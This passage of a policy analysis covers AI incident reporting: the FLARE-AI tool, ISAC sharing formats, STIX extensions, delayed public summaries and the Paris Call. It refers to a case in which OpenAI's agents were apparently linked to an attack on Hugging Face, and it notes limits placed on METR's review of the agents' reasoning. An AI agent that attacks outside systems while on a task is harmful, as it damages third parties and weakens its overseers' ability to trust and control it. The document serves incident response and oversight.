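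The person can then download the report or send it to several recipients. FLARE-AI suggests AI developers, security agencies and incident databases based on the person's answers, and converts the report into the formats that some of them use. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. In the Hugging Face case, JFrog could receive a description of the flaw while a public database received a summary that left out that description.

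The amount of information in a FLARE-AI report should not be an obstacle. Longpre and colleagues count 22 kinds of information in it, compared with 21 in the OECD's form and 17 in CISA's. Several organisations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports, and two people from the OECD were among the 49 experts who advised on the design.

The plan largely leaves out ISACs. Longpre and colleagues consulted 32 organisations, none of them an ISAC, and the formats they describe do not include STIX. FLARE-AI would need a way to apply TLP labels and to check that the person submitting a report belongs to the ISAC. The OECD's AIM would also have to start accepting submissions.

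FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company with a legal duty to report would still need another form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the system leads people to report more often.

### Adding AI to the ISACs' format

ISACs could also agree on a STIX extension that records an AI system's model, version, tools, permissions and level of autonomy. A hospital's software could then check the model and version against the hospital's list of AI products and alert an engineer if they matched.

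An extension could also reduce the work of reporting to the OECD. If it used the OECD's categories for an AI system's task and autonomy, software could copy them into an OECD report. A person would still have to describe the harm and remove confidential details.

ISACs would also need to agree on a vocabulary for attacks. Chang and colleagues give each technique in Cisco's framework a code, such as AITech-1.1 for direct prompt injection. In December 2025 they judged that MITRE ATLAS did not cover threats involving several agents and their tools. Such threats were central to the Hugging Face case. Cisco has an interest in promoting its own framework, and MITRE may have since filled the gap. An extension could allow codes from both frameworks.

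Adoption is the larger difficulty, since security products that don't support the latest version of STIX probably wouldn't support an AI extension either. An ISAC could start by using the extension in its analysts' own tools to help them find related reports, even if members still received warnings as prose.

### Publishing a summary later

A company could instead report confidentially to its ISAC, which would publish a summary once the danger had passed. The proposed SAFE exchange would work similarly.

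The Hugging Face case shows why the delay should vary with the information. OT-ISAC could not name the vulnerable product on 24 July because nobody had disclosed it, so a reader who ran JFrog's software had no way to know it needed attention. By 28 July, JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026). Withholding the name until a patch was ready protected other customers, but a longer delay would have left them exposed. OpenAI's full explanation came out four weeks later, which was soon enough for most policy work.

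An ISAC could submit such a summary under an existing category on the OECD's form, which is for people who are not directly involved but have "partial or substantial knowledge of the incident". The ISAC could attach a cleaned-up copy of its own alert as the compulsory supporting material, instead of a bank's logs.

Combining several cases would offer more protection. If ten banks reported the same weakness in their AI assistants, FS-ISAC could publish one summary that described the harm and gave the number of banks. The OECD would need to record that number, or ten incidents would look like one. A summary about a single, unusual AI product would still be easy to trace, so the ISAC might have to withhold it.

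A warning to the victim should never wait for publication. Australia's government could have kept a notice about the Medicare portal confidential while it checked its systems.

### Would companies say less?

A shared form saves a company some writing, but the possibility of publication could easily cost it more. In the earlier example, a leak would cost the bank $300,000 in lost business. Suppose a single form saves the bank $500 of staff time. The saving disappears if publication raises the chance of identifying the bank by more than one in 600:

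$500 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 0.17%

If publication adds one percentage point to that chance, the bank's expected cost rises by $3,000, six times what it saved. The bank could then report nothing, or send a vaguer report that is less useful to the other banks too. An ISAC that adopted a shared form could therefore receive less candid reports, which would make its warnings less useful.

METR's investigation offers some evidence of how publication affects what people write. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and said that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where indicated in the report.

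OpenAI also limited the period under review, asking METR and Redwood to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). METR says the official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. On either account, the review excluded the agents' behaviour in May and OpenAI's own response, both of which a regulator would want to know about.

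OpenAI still published a great deal, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly stay silent. A bank that has stopped an attack nobody else knows about can choose whether to publish. It is safer for the bank to write the basic facts once, keep everything confidential by default, and then decide whether to approve a separate public version. Refusing should not affect its access to the ISAC's help.

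This would give the OECD fewer reports than automatic publication would in theory, and companies might approve only the flattering ones. The ISAC could partly correct for this by publishing the total number of AI incidents its members reported, including those it could not describe.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

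Without a deadline, a company could wait three months to tell a government about a breach and still argue it had kept its promise. The signatories could require a private alert to the victim within a day of discovery, followed by a warning to the relevant ISACs and a later public report for the OECD. Counting from discovery would be fairer than counting from the attack, since OpenAI needed a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. But it would also reward companies that don't look very hard for breaches, so the public report should give the dates of both the attack and its discovery.
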